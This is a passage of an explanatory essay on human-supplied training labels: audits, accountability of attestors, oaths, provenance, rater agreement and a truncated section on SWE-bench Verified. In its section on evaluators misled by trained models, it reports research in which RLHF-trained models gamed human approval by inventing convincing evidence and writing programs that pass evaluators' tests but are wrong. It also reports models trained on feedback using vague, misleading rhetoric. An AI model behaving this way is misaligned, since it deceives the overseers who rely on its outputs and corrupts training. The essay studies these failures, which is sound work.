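Where such a program exists, the developer could use it as the checker. Audits are more useful when a better check exists but is impractical to run on every answer. For example, the developer could train on a short test suite and run a much longer one on a sample. Egashira and colleagues tried something similar by switching to the perfect checker at intervals. Using it once every 10 steps was mostly enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required using it once every 2 steps.

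Without a better program, a person or another model has to supply the labels, so the correction for a check's mistakes depends on attestation, the auditor's word. The developer can at least choose the sample at random, since an auditor who chose which answers to examine could leave out a whole class of errors. Moya and colleagues show that random audits can estimate the right correction on average if every accepted answer has a known chance of being selected.

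Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose 6% of accepted answers are wrong, and an auditor mislabels 5% of answers in both directions. She catches 95% of the errors, which is 5.7% of all the answers she examines. She also flags 5% of the 94% that are correct, which adds 4.7%. The apparent share of errors is 10.4%, and nearly half of the answers she flags are correct. The formula for noisy rewards gives the same result:

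0.05 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.104

An auditor with a 5% error rate would report errors in 5% of accepted answers even if all of them were correct. If it reports errors in 10.4%, a developer who knows its error rate can estimate the true share as (0.104 − 0.05) / 0.9, or 6%. But the estimate is sensitive to that rate. If the true share is 6% and the auditor actually mislabels 8% of answers, it will report errors in 13.0%, and a developer who still assumes 5% will estimate 8.9%.

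Moya and colleagues leave imperfect audits to future work, but their method should still work fairly well with mistakes of this kind. If every accepted answer has at least a 5% chance of being flagged, that baseline discourages acceptance in general, and the correction already removes any such general effect. The remaining signal points in the right direction at 90% of the strength it would have with a perfect audit, though individual updates would be noisier.

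Systematic mistakes are more serious for an auditor, as they are for a checker. If the auditor believes that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year, she will approve the faulty program every time she sees it. She would give the same labels whether or not the developer needs the program to work for 1900, so adding them to the training record would not reveal the error.

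## What accountability a vouched label provides

Knowing the auditor's name would let the developer ask why she approved the program, find the others she approved and have someone else check them, although it would not correct her mistake about leap years. All three steps depend on accountability, which means that an attestor is identifiable, has to give reasons and is open to correction or sanction.

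Suppose a labelling company hires a pharmacist called Anna Reyes to approve or reject replies to medical questions. One reply tells a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe if he takes it with food. Reyes approves it, although food does not remove the added risk of bleeding. By the time a second pharmacist notices the mistake, a developer has already trained a model on the label.

### What a name makes possible

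Because her name is on the label, the developer knows whose judgement it was. The developer can look up the other 400 replies she approved and have some re-examined, starting with those about blood thinners. If the company had supplied its labels anonymously, the developer would have to suspect every label in the batch equally.

Answerability means that the developer can demand Reyes's reasons for her label. She might admit that she stopped reading after the opening sentence, which described warfarin correctly, and her other labels would then be suspect. Or she might point out that her instructions told her to judge only the tone of each reply, which would cast doubt on every label that anyone produced under those instructions.

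Sanction means she can lose something, such as her pay for the batch or future work from the company. Correction means others can challenge the label and the developer can change or withdraw it. The second pharmacist challenged the label, and the developer can now mark the reply as unsafe.

None of this makes a label true. The reply was dangerous before anyone asked Reyes about it, because of what ibuprofen and warfarin do together in the body. All four can also be used against a correct label. If Reyes had rejected the reply, raters without medical training might have outvoted her, and the company might have docked her pay and replaced her correct label with a wrong one.

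*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a standard definition of accountability from the study of government. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a person, such as a superior, or a body, such as a court. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition implies attribution, because the forum needs to know whose conduct it is judging. Correction falls under consequences, which include a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decisions.

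Bovens argues that being held to account differs from merely providing information because consequences are possible, even if nobody imposes any. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" partly because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but are still effective at getting mistakes corrected. A labelling scheme that never fines anyone could therefore still provide accountability if a challenge can change a label.

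Transparency alone does not provide accountability, because a labelling company might publish the names and qualifications of all its pharmacists but refuse to let anyone question them. Accountability also depends on who can ask the questions. Reyes answers to the company and the company answers to the developer, but a patient who follows the model's advice may have no way to question Reyes or the company.

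### How accountants sign off

Accountants have made sign-off a regulated procedure. AT Section 101, the US attestation standard, requires the accountant to be independent, know the subject and gather enough evidence to support a conclusion. The accountant's report identifies the subject, the criteria and any significant reservations, and it carries the firm's signature and a date. The firm also has to keep documentation of the work, which a later critic can examine.

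The wording of the report shows how much work the accountant did before signing. After an examination, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the subject meets the criteria, which provides reasonable assurance but not a guarantee. After a review, the accountant reports only whether they found anything suggesting that it does not.

The word "approved" on Reyes's label does not show how thoroughly she checked the reply. She might have looked up both drugs in a reference work, or she might have skimmed the reply for anything alarming. If labelers had to state which they had done, a developer could weight the two kinds of approval differently. Mistakes would also be easier to judge, because missing a well-known interaction is a much worse failure after a thorough check than after a skim.

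### Whether accountable people judge better

Knowing she may have to explain herself might make Reyes more careful. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments and found that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on whom people answer to and for what.

Accountability tends to help when people have not yet committed to an answer, do not know what their audience thinks and expect it to care about accuracy. People who know the audience's opinion can save effort by adopting it, which Tetlock calls the acceptability heuristic. Otherwise, they have to anticipate a range of objections and may notice flaws in their own reasoning.

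If Reyes knows before she starts that another pharmacist may question any of her approvals, she has a reason to read each reply to the end. But if she has noticed that the company's reviewers like warm and confident replies, the same pressure may lead her to approve more replies of that kind. Tetlock pointed out in an interview with Beck (2017) that politicians spend a lot of time with pollsters to learn the public mood. Labelers could similarly learn their reviewers' tastes by noting which labels the reviewers overturn.

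*Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy in which the participants were professionals from several agencies. Accountability could sometimes lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Researchers have also compared process accountability, where people answer for how they reach a judgement, with outcome accountability, where they answer for whether the result is good. Under the first, Reyes would have to explain how she assessed the reply. Under the second, the company would only compare her verdict with a known answer.

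Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, found that experiments mostly favour process accountability. It made people less likely to let past spending keep them investing in a failing course of action. They also searched for information more thoroughly and gave probabilities that better matched how often things happened. One explanation is that outcome accountability demands accuracy without guidance on how to achieve it, and may raise stress enough to make thinking rigid.

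Outcome accountability did better on some tasks. In one study it lowered performance on simple analytical tasks but raised it on tasks that required people to take in a whole pattern at once. In another, people who were held accountable for their accuracy were less likely to follow a rule the experimenters had given them. Patil and colleagues take this as a sign that outcome accountability can push people to look for better methods, although abandoning a rule that works would make them less accurate.

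Patil and colleagues have reservations about applying these experiments to real organisations. People under process accountability usually did not know which procedures their evaluators approved of, so they had to choose one they could defend to anybody. Most organisations tell their staff which procedures to follow, and the same pressure could make staff conform even to a bad procedure. Labelers are usually in this position, because they work from written guidelines. If those guidelines cover only tone, a labeler can follow them perfectly and still approve dangerous advice.

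The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently in ways unrelated to process or outcome. Researchers often told people under process accountability that someone would interview them about their decisions, which may have made them feel that their views mattered. People under outcome accountability sometimes had no interview and only received a bonus for good results. The advantage of process accountability might therefore come partly from feeling respected. Patil and colleagues note that changing a word or two can turn a polite request for an explanation into a demand.

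On this evidence, a company that wants careful labels has some reason to ask labelers for explanations, tell them in advance that it will ask, and not reveal its reviewers' opinions to them. None of the experiments that Patil and colleagues describe measured how these practices affect labels for training a language model.

### Oaths and signatures

A company could also ask Reyes to declare that she has read each reply in full. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of such declarations, reported in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*. They recruited 21,506 people in the UK and the US to play an online game about taxes. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, reported their own earnings and paid 35% of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. Participants could lie without consequence (Scientific American, *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*).

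The measure of honesty was tax compliance, which is reported income divided by actual income. Some participants took no oath, and the rest took one of 21 oaths. Ten of the oaths raised compliance significantly, by an estimated 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Average compliance was 82.3% without an oath, 85.0% with a plain promise to provide honest information, and 89.7% when the promise specified honesty "when reporting my final income from the sorting task". With this last oath, the share of tax lost to under-reporting fell from 21.9% to 11.6%.

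Some oaths had almost no effect. Compliance was 82.7% among people who promised honesty "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens". Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best. Retyping the oath was hardly better than ticking a box, and taking it immediately before reporting was only slightly better than taking it before the sorting task.

These results suggest that "I have read this reply to the end" would be a better declaration than a general promise to be honest. But the game tested only honesty, because participants could know exactly what they had earned and just had to decide whether to admit it. A declaration might stop Reyes from approving a reply she hasn't read, but it cannot help if she has read the reply carefully and sincerely believes that food makes ibuprofen safe.

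An earlier finding on signatures turned out to be unreliable. In 2012, Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people gave more honest answers on a form if they signed a declaration before filling it in rather than after. The evidence was two small laboratory studies and a field experiment with an insurance company's forms. The five researchers later ran six more experiments with two others. None found an effect, including a direct replication with 1,235 participants.

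Some of the researchers then wrote in Scientific American's *When We're Wrong, It's Our Responsibility as Scientists to Say So* that the two groups of insurance customers probably differed in their actual driving, not in how honestly they reported it. By then, governments around the world had spent considerable time and money trying the method. The journal retracted the paper in 2021. Its notice, *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, cites evidence from Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson that cast doubt on the data's validity.

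Zickfeld and colleagues' results do not support the 2012 claim. All their participants took the oath before reporting their income, so the experiment did not compare signing first with signing last.

### How often someone must catch a careless label

More than two-thirds of the people who took no oath in the tax game reported honestly, even though lying would have cost them nothing. Sanctions are for the rest. Suppose that skimming a reply instead of reading it saves Reyes 4 dollars' worth of time, and that being caught costs her 100 dollars. If the chance of being caught is p, skimming costs her 100p dollars on average, so it stops paying when

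100p ≥ 4, or p ≥ 0.04

The company must therefore catch at least 4% of her careless labels. In general, the minimum share is the saving divided by the penalty. If being caught would cost Reyes 10,000 dollars in future work, catching one careless label in 2,500 would be enough. The larger penalty is one advantage of using a named professional rather than an anonymous worker, who may be able to open a new account after losing the old one.

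The calculation assumes a penalty for each careless label the company catches. If the company can only fine her 100 dollars for a whole batch after she finishes it, skimming 30 replies saves her 120 dollars, and she comes out ahead even if she is certain to be caught.

Detecting carelessness is harder than the formula suggests. A log might show that Reyes approved a long reply within two seconds, but usually the company can see only whether a label was right. She can be right by luck or wrong despite taking care, so the deterrent is how much carelessness raises her chance of a penalty. Suppose 30% of her careless labels and 5% of her careful ones are wrong. The share of labels the company has to audit then depends on what the audit can detect.

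| What the audit detects | Penalised if careless | Penalised if careful | Share of labels to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness itself | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| Wrong labels, without error | 30% | 5% | 16% |
| Wrong labels, with a 5% error rate in both directions | 32% | 9.5% | 18% |
| Disagreement with another person's taste | 42% | 40% | No share is enough |

The last row might describe a question such as which of two sound replies is kinder. Reasonable people disagree so often on this that carelessness barely changes Reyes's chance of a penalty. Even if the company audited every label, skimming would cost her only 2 dollars more in expected penalties than careful reading, while saving her 4 dollars. Raising the penalty would in theory restore the incentive to read carefully, but careful labelers would then be penalized almost entirely for honest disagreement, so they would do better to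 guess what the auditor likes.

Sanctions can therefore encourage care only if some labels can be checked or carelessness leaves some other trace. Companies can make some labels checkable by planting questions with known answers. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes a proposal to give labelers who get such questions wrong more of them, until a statistical test can identify those who are answering at random. The paper also cites advice to ask labelers for a short explanation of each answer, even if nobody reads it.

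Planted questions can also improve labels that nobody can check, but only if labelers cannot tell which questions are planted. If Reyes can recognise them, she has a reason to be careful with those and skim the rest.

### Withdrawing a label

When the second pharmacist reports the mistake, the developer has to find the label and everything that depended on it. This requires a record made at the time, with at least five entries.

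| Entry | What it allows in Reyes's case |
|---|---|
| Attestor | Asking her for reasons and finding her other labels |
| Evidence seen | Checking which version of the reply she read, and whether she could see the patient's question |
| Instructions | Distinguishing her mistake from a mistake in the guidelines |
| Date | Finding out which guidelines and medical advice were current, and which training runs came later |
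| Models trained on it | Knowing which models to test, correct or retrain |

Such a record is a form of data provenance, the documentation of where data came from and what happened to it. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues warn in *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) that people may edit a data source over time and that earlier versions may become inaccessible. The record should therefore include copies of the reply and the instructions, because a link might later lead to something Reyes never saw.

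The list of models can be long. Her label may have been used to train a reward model, which then scored thousands of replies from a second model. The second model's answers may then have become demonstrations for a third, whose developer may never have heard of Reyes. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training on another model's output can pass on its biases and add a second layer of uncertainty about sources.

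Withdrawing the label keeps it out of future training and lets the developer warn anyone who received a copy of the dataset, but it does not change a model that has already learned from the label. As Hohensinner and colleagues explain, a model's parameters do not link back to the training data. Researchers are working on ways to delete information by editing individual parameters, but there is no general way yet to erase the effect of particular data from a trained language model.

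Even with a complete log of every update, the label's effect would be hard to remove. Consider a model with a single parameter that starts at 0, where each label moves the parameter halfway towards a target. A bad label with a target of 10 moves it to 5, and a good label with a target of 7 then moves it to 6. Subtracting the bad label's update of 5 leaves 1, but if the model had never seen the bad label, the good one would have moved the parameter from 0 to 3.5. The size of each update depends on where earlier updates left the parameter, so removing one requires recalculating all the later ones.

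The reliable remedy is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the label was used and repeat the training without it. If the label was first used to train a reward model, the developer has to retrain that too. Retraining is expensive, and a single label among tens of thousands may have had no noticeable effect. Retraining is easier to justify if a faulty guideline produced hundreds of similar mistakes.

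A less demanding option is to train the model further on correct answers to similar questions and then test whether it still recommends ibuprofen to patients on warfarin. This may change the answers without removing every effect of the label, and it doesn't help users who have already followed the advice.

### What papers report about their labelers

Published research seldom includes the information that such a record would need. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, examined a random sample of 200 machine-learning papers from 2013 to 2018, drawn from fields ranging from medicine to the humanities. Of these, 45 appeared to have used new labels that people had produced for the study. Many of the 45 left out basic facts about how they did so:

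- 19 papers (42%) did not indicate who the labelers were.
- 22 (49%) gave no information about the labelers' instructions.
- 38 (84%) gave no details of any training for the labelers.
- 31 (69%) did not mention whether more than one person labelled each item.
- 40 (89%) did not link to the labelled data.

Only six papers stated that several people had labelled every item, and three of those reported how well the labelers agreed. An earlier study by the same group, of papers that used Twitter data, found somewhat better reporting of who the labelers were. About 75% of the papers with new labels gave some information about them, but none reported how much it paid crowdworkers.

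Researchers may have trained their labelers well and not mentioned it, so a missing detail does not prove bad practice. The sample is also small and predates the training of today's language models on ratings, so these percentages may not apply to current developers. But a reader who finds a suspicious label in one of these datasets would often have no one to ask about it.

Geiger and colleagues also described their own labelling, which shows how reasons can help correct labels when others can check them. At least four people read each paper independently, and on average they all agreed on only 48% of the answers. Most disagreements arose because some labellers had missed a passage that others had found, and they usually changed their answers once they saw it. They didn't have to rely on anyone's authority, because they could all read the same page.

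## How accurate vouched labels are

Geiger and colleagues' labelers could settle most disagreements by rereading the paper they were labeling. A pharmacist who approves a reply, or a user who prefers one reply to another, usually has no text that would settle whether the label is right. A developer who trains on such labels has to estimate how often they are right, which depends on what each label is meant to show.

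When Reyes labels a reply about warfarin as safe, the label is accurate if the reply is safe. When a user reports that he prefers reply A, the label is accurate if he does prefer it, regardless of the facts about warfarin.

Developers do not always say which kind of label they want. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how DeepMind researchers asked raters whether replies broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". The paper treats these labels as evidence about an objective matter, since a reply either offers financial advice or doesn't. A question such as "Which reply is more helpful?" is less clear, because the developer could want the rater's own taste or a prediction of which reply would do the user more good.

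### Whether a rating reports a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings may not report any preference at all, based on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. A 1964 study of public opinion found that, on several political issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave essentially random answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Other people form a preference on the spot, so their answer depends on the wording. For example, they choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate".

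A developer can detect both problems by asking the same question again, either later or in different words. Repetition does not reveal a third problem, which is that raters may interpret the same question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can still answer consistently.

In two datasets of ratings, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Those verdicts depended on which raters the developer kept, but removing any group of raters would reverse some close votes, so 18.6% is not the share of labels that were wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ratings reflect stable preferences, especially when one reply is clearly better.

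Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and explained their choices on a separate page. For four of the 20 pairs, that page showed the reply they had rejected as their choice. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases. One participant had chosen a reply that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. He was then shown the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and he praised it as specific and accurate.

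The swap came after the choice, so the experiment does not show that the choices were careless. The page also showed only one reply, which made the swap harder to notice, and some participants who had not objected at the time described it afterwards. The result casts more doubt on explanations than on choices. A labelling company may ask for reasons to make labelers more careful, but a sensible reason beside a label does not prove that the labeler chose the label for that reason.

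### Agreement rates

Developers often cannot measure accuracy directly, so they measure how often raters agree. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, on 56.1% of pairs. Two people choosing at random would agree on 50%. The dataset's own researchers agreed with its annotators on 63%.

The figure also depends on what counts as agreement. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), two annotators graded 60 replies that a language model gave after exposure to misinformation. They gave different grades to 18 replies, but only two of those disagreements crossed the threshold that mattered for the study's main result.

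| Task | Who is compared | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two chatbot replies | Crowdworkers and existing labels | Same choice | 56.1% |
| The same | The dataset's researchers and its annotators | Same choice | 63% |
| Grading replies for harm | Two annotators | Same grade | 70% |
| The same | The same two annotators | Same side of the threshold | 97% |
| Answering questions about machine-learning papers | At least four trained labelers | All give the same answer | 48% |

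The last row, from Geiger and colleagues, is not comparable with the others because four people have more chances to disagree than two.

Agreement rates among experts are harder to obtain, because measuring agreement requires at least two experts per item. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent expert-labelled datasets typically use only one or two, because few people know a specialised subject well enough.

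Agreement rates can also leave out the worst raters, because researchers may exclude them before calculating the rate. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which asked people whether "they" referred to one person or several, the researchers had to disregard 23 of 41 crowdworkers because of inattention and poor work.

Under strong assumptions, an agreement rate implies an accuracy. Suppose a question has two possible answers, two raters are each right with probability q, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

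agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 63% implies that each rater is right about 76% of the time, assuming that one reply is in fact better and that the raters' mistakes are unrelated. The second assumption is often false.

### Majority votes and shared errors

If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

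0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The vote raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%, and more raters would raise it further. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* quotes Anthropic researchers who counted on this effect, hoping that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as worthwhile as a smaller dataset with more checking.

Now suppose all three raters give the same wrong answers to 20% of questions and answer the rest correctly. They always agree, and the majority is right only 80% of the time. In an intermediate case, they all give the same wrong answers to 10% of questions, and their mistakes on the rest are independent.

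| Raters' mistakes | Two raters agree | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 68% | 89.6% |
| Half of them shared | 82% | 86.9% |
| All shared | 100% | 80% |

Each rater is right 80% of the time in every row, yet the majority becomes less accurate as agreement rises. A developer who chose the set of labels with the highest agreement would choose the least accurate one. Adding raters does not solve this, since in the middle row even a thousand raters could not get more than 90% of the answers right.

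Voting can also make labels less accurate. If each rater has only a 40% chance of noticing that taking ibuprofen with food does not make it safe to combine with warfarin, a majority of three raters will notice only 35% of the time.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence of shared errors among people with relevant skills. Students with Python experience judged whether programs were correct. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with one another, but only 0.49 with the results of a full test suite (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). If the students' mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two students' judgements would have been about 0.49², or 0.24.

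This is probably because they all checked programs in the same way. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so most of them would have missed the same faults. Errors in the full test suite could also explain some of the gap.

### Evaluators misled by trained models

The students' judgements came from an experiment on whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to recognise. Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens and defend its answers, and another to write programs. People judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

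Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that people approved) rose sharply.

| Task | Source of the reward in training | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Model of people's judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
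| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent as much time on the later outputs as on the earlier ones. After training, the first model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The second model wrote tangled programs that passed every test the evaluators tried but failed others.

A later examination of the code casts doubt on whether this result arose naturally. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models did not see the passage at all. The trained model therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could earn more reward only by making its answers more convincing.

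They repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, written reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

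The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They pointed out that many companies also shorten text to save computation, and that real judges with little time cannot check a long source either. They still described the effect as unintended.

The critique does not undermine the finding that evaluators approved wrong outputs much more often when training had rewarded a model for persuasion and given it little chance to be right. It is still unclear how often ordinary training creates those conditions. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

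*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with other measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's replies received the top rating from evaluators, but in a simulated marketplace the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. These figures describe ratings and wording, so they do not show how often people come to believe something false.

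### Confirmation bias in judges

Seeing a model's answer can be enough to influence a judge, even if the model was not trained to persuade, because people tend to look for and favour evidence for what they already believe. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which judges knew that a model was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They were right 55% of the time when they guessed alone and 71% of the time after questioning GPT-3.5 about the problem. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by always accepting them. The odds that participants gave the model's answer rose about 4.5-fold on average when it was right, and still rose about 2.2-fold when it was wrong.

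Some participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This gave no significant overall advantage, though in an exploratory analysis these participants did better when the model was wrong.

The second study gave judges more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions of the same kinds, read GPT-4's answer to each and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4. The judges' accuracy was 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, again no better than the model's 75%.

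Researching the questions made the freelancers more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, including in a group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The questions were hard, so the pages they found may have misled them regardless of what they believed at the start. Another ten people answered without seeing the model's answers and were right 73% of the time. Two of the ten did better than all 106 freelancers and two did worse than nearly all of them, so the group is too small and varied to show whether seeing the model's answers made people less accurate.

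A judge can be 74% accurate and still catch none of the model's mistakes. If the model is right 75% of the time, a judge who approves everything it proposes will be too, but her approval adds no information to the model's answers.

Labelers who work from a model's suggestions can end up copying the model. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to test the model, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 for some categories, largely because people had copied its suggestions.

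### Model output presented as human judgement

Those annotators had permission to see a model's suggestions. A labeler who is paid by the item can also paste the question into a chatbot and submit the answer as her own. Researchers first measured this practice among crowdworkers in 2023, and it remains a concern for people who collect data, as the title of a 2026 community survey suggests: *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*

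If a labeler copies a label from a chatbot, the attestation is false, because the developer is relying on a person who did not make the judgement. The label may still be correct, and the chatbot may know more about warfarin than the labeler does. If three labelers paste the question into the same chatbot, they will nearly always agree, so a majority vote will add almost nothing.

Chatbot use also undermines audits. *Beyond Belief* excluded a language model's grades from its results because it would be circular for one model to grade another's output. An auditor who secretly uses a chatbot reintroduces that circularity and may approve mistakes that the chatbot shares with the model being audited.

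A label may not show where it came from, since a chosen letter or a score of 4 looks the same whether a person or a model produced it. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes testing whether a model's labels can pass for human ones, judging them by how closely they match human reasoning and subjectivity as well as by correctness. If they can pass, a developer would have to watch how labelers work instead of inspecting the labels they submit.

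### Letting evidence overturn an expert's label

A model can also improve human labels if it has to give evidence and the person can reject it. Huang and colleagues tested this on claims from AI-written research reports. PhD-level specialists each checked reports on questions from their own field, choosing the ones they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists knew they had to pass such tests to receive full pay.

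Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% of the test claims correctly, but this figure depends heavily on the mix of claims. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143 test claims, so an expert who rejected everything would have scored 84%. If the experts got all 23 true claims right, they caught 53% of the planted errors. At the same success rates, they would have labelled about 87% of the ordinary claims correctly, because only 27% of those were unsupported. The result is still worrying, because the experts missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors.

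Huang and colleagues then applied a protocol they call Audit-then-Score:

1. The current record holds a label for each claim and the reasons for it.
2. A model checks every claim. Where it disagrees with the record, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. An auditor compares the two cases and changes the label if the model's case is stronger.
4. The model receives its score against the corrected record, which the next model can challenge in turn.

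The experts acted as auditors in three rounds, each with a stronger model. Accuracy on the test claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9%. In the first round, the experts and the model together did better than either did alone.

| Expert's first label | Model's verdict | Claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
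| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts accepted most of the valid corrections, and the model misled them on only four claims. None of the 16 shared errors was corrected, because a claim reaches the auditor only if someone disputes it. Stronger models in later rounds could challenge some of these errors, but an error shared by every model and expert would remain after any number of rounds.

Recchia and colleagues' judges did not gain in this way, although they too had recorded a guess before seeing the model's answer. Huang and colleagues' experts knew their subjects, had already written down their reasons and had to compare two cases. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered most. The planted errors may also make the protocol look more accurate than it is, because any model inclined to reject claims would do well on a test where five claims in six are false.

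Experts spent 65.5% of their time on the original labels and 34.5% on all three rounds of audits, as the number of claims that needed work fell from 621 to 182. When experts audited a random three-quarters of the disputes, the final accuracy was 89.5%, almost as high as when they audited all of them. When they audited a quarter, it was 76.2%.

### Labels as evidence with an error rate

These results suggest that a developer should treat a label as evidence and ask how much more often raters approve right outputs than wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct and evaluators approve 80% of the correct ones. With Wen and colleagues' false positive rate from before training, 29.6%, the share of approved programs that are correct is

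0.8 / (0.8 + 0.296) = 73%

It falls to 63% with the post-training rate of 47.9%. The evaluators are the same people working just as hard, but their approval is weaker evidence because the programs have changed. An error rate therefore depends on the rater, the task and the model, and a developer has to measure it again as the model learns.

The number of approvals matters only to the extent that they are independent. At the earlier rate, three independent approvals would raise the probability that a program is correct from 50% to about 95%. If all three evaluators relied on the same simple test, the probability would be 73%, the same as after one approval.

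A reward model's usual score, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, is a poor way to discover bad labels. Wu trained reward models on the HH-RLHF dataset after reversing some of its labels at random. Reversing 10% lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points for a small model. Reversing about 16% halved the average gap between the small model's scores for the better and worse replies. For a larger model, halving the gap took about 33%. Reversals did much more damage when Wu concentrated them on pairs close in quality, where raters are also most likely to disagree.

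Planted questions are a better method, since they can measure a rater's error rate as well as encourage care. The planted outputs should come from the current model, in roughly the proportions it produces them. If Reyes approves 6 of 40 replies that other pharmacists have confirmed are dangerous, her estimated false positive rate is 15%, though with so few replies the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 29%. Questions of taste have no known answer to plant, but the company can show her the same pair again with the order reversed. If she changes her mind on 30% of pairs, at least that share of her choices reflects something other than a stable preference.

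## When vouching is taken for checking

A developer who plants questions to measure Reyes's error rate already knows that the labels depend on her word. Dataset descriptions often obscure that their labels depend on someone's word. A publisher may call a set of tasks "verified" when people read and approved them. Anyone who mistakes that approval for a check sees no reason to plant questions or arrange an audit, and so relies on an attestation without testing it.

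The mistake arises in at least five ways:

- The name of a dataset promises a check.
- Readers treat an answer key as fact because experts wrote it.
- A publisher offers the number of reviewers as proof of quality.
- Reviewers approve items without examining the part that matters.
- Researchers report a language model's verdict as a verified result.

High agreement among raters and valid digital signatures can both mislead, since raters may share an error and a person can sign a false statement.

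Most of the documented cases concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Their test suites and answer keys work like the reference answers behind a verifiable reward, in that a checker compares a model's output with something a person stored. A faulty benchmark test gives a wrong measure of a model's ability, and if it were used in training, it would change the model itself.

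### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, measures whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from an issue, usually a report of a fault, in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the repair, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. The benchmark reuses tests written by the programmers who made the original repair. Some of these tests fail before the repair and pass after it. Others pass both before and after, and check that a repair hasn't broken the rest of the program. The model can't see any of the tests, and its repair must pass all of them.

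Passing the tests shows that a repair is right only if the tests fit the issue. The programmers wrote the tests to check their own repair, not other people's. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the library scikit-learn, where the reported issue was that a setting had no effect. To pass, a repair had to produce a warning in the exact words the programmers had settled on in a discussion the model could not see.

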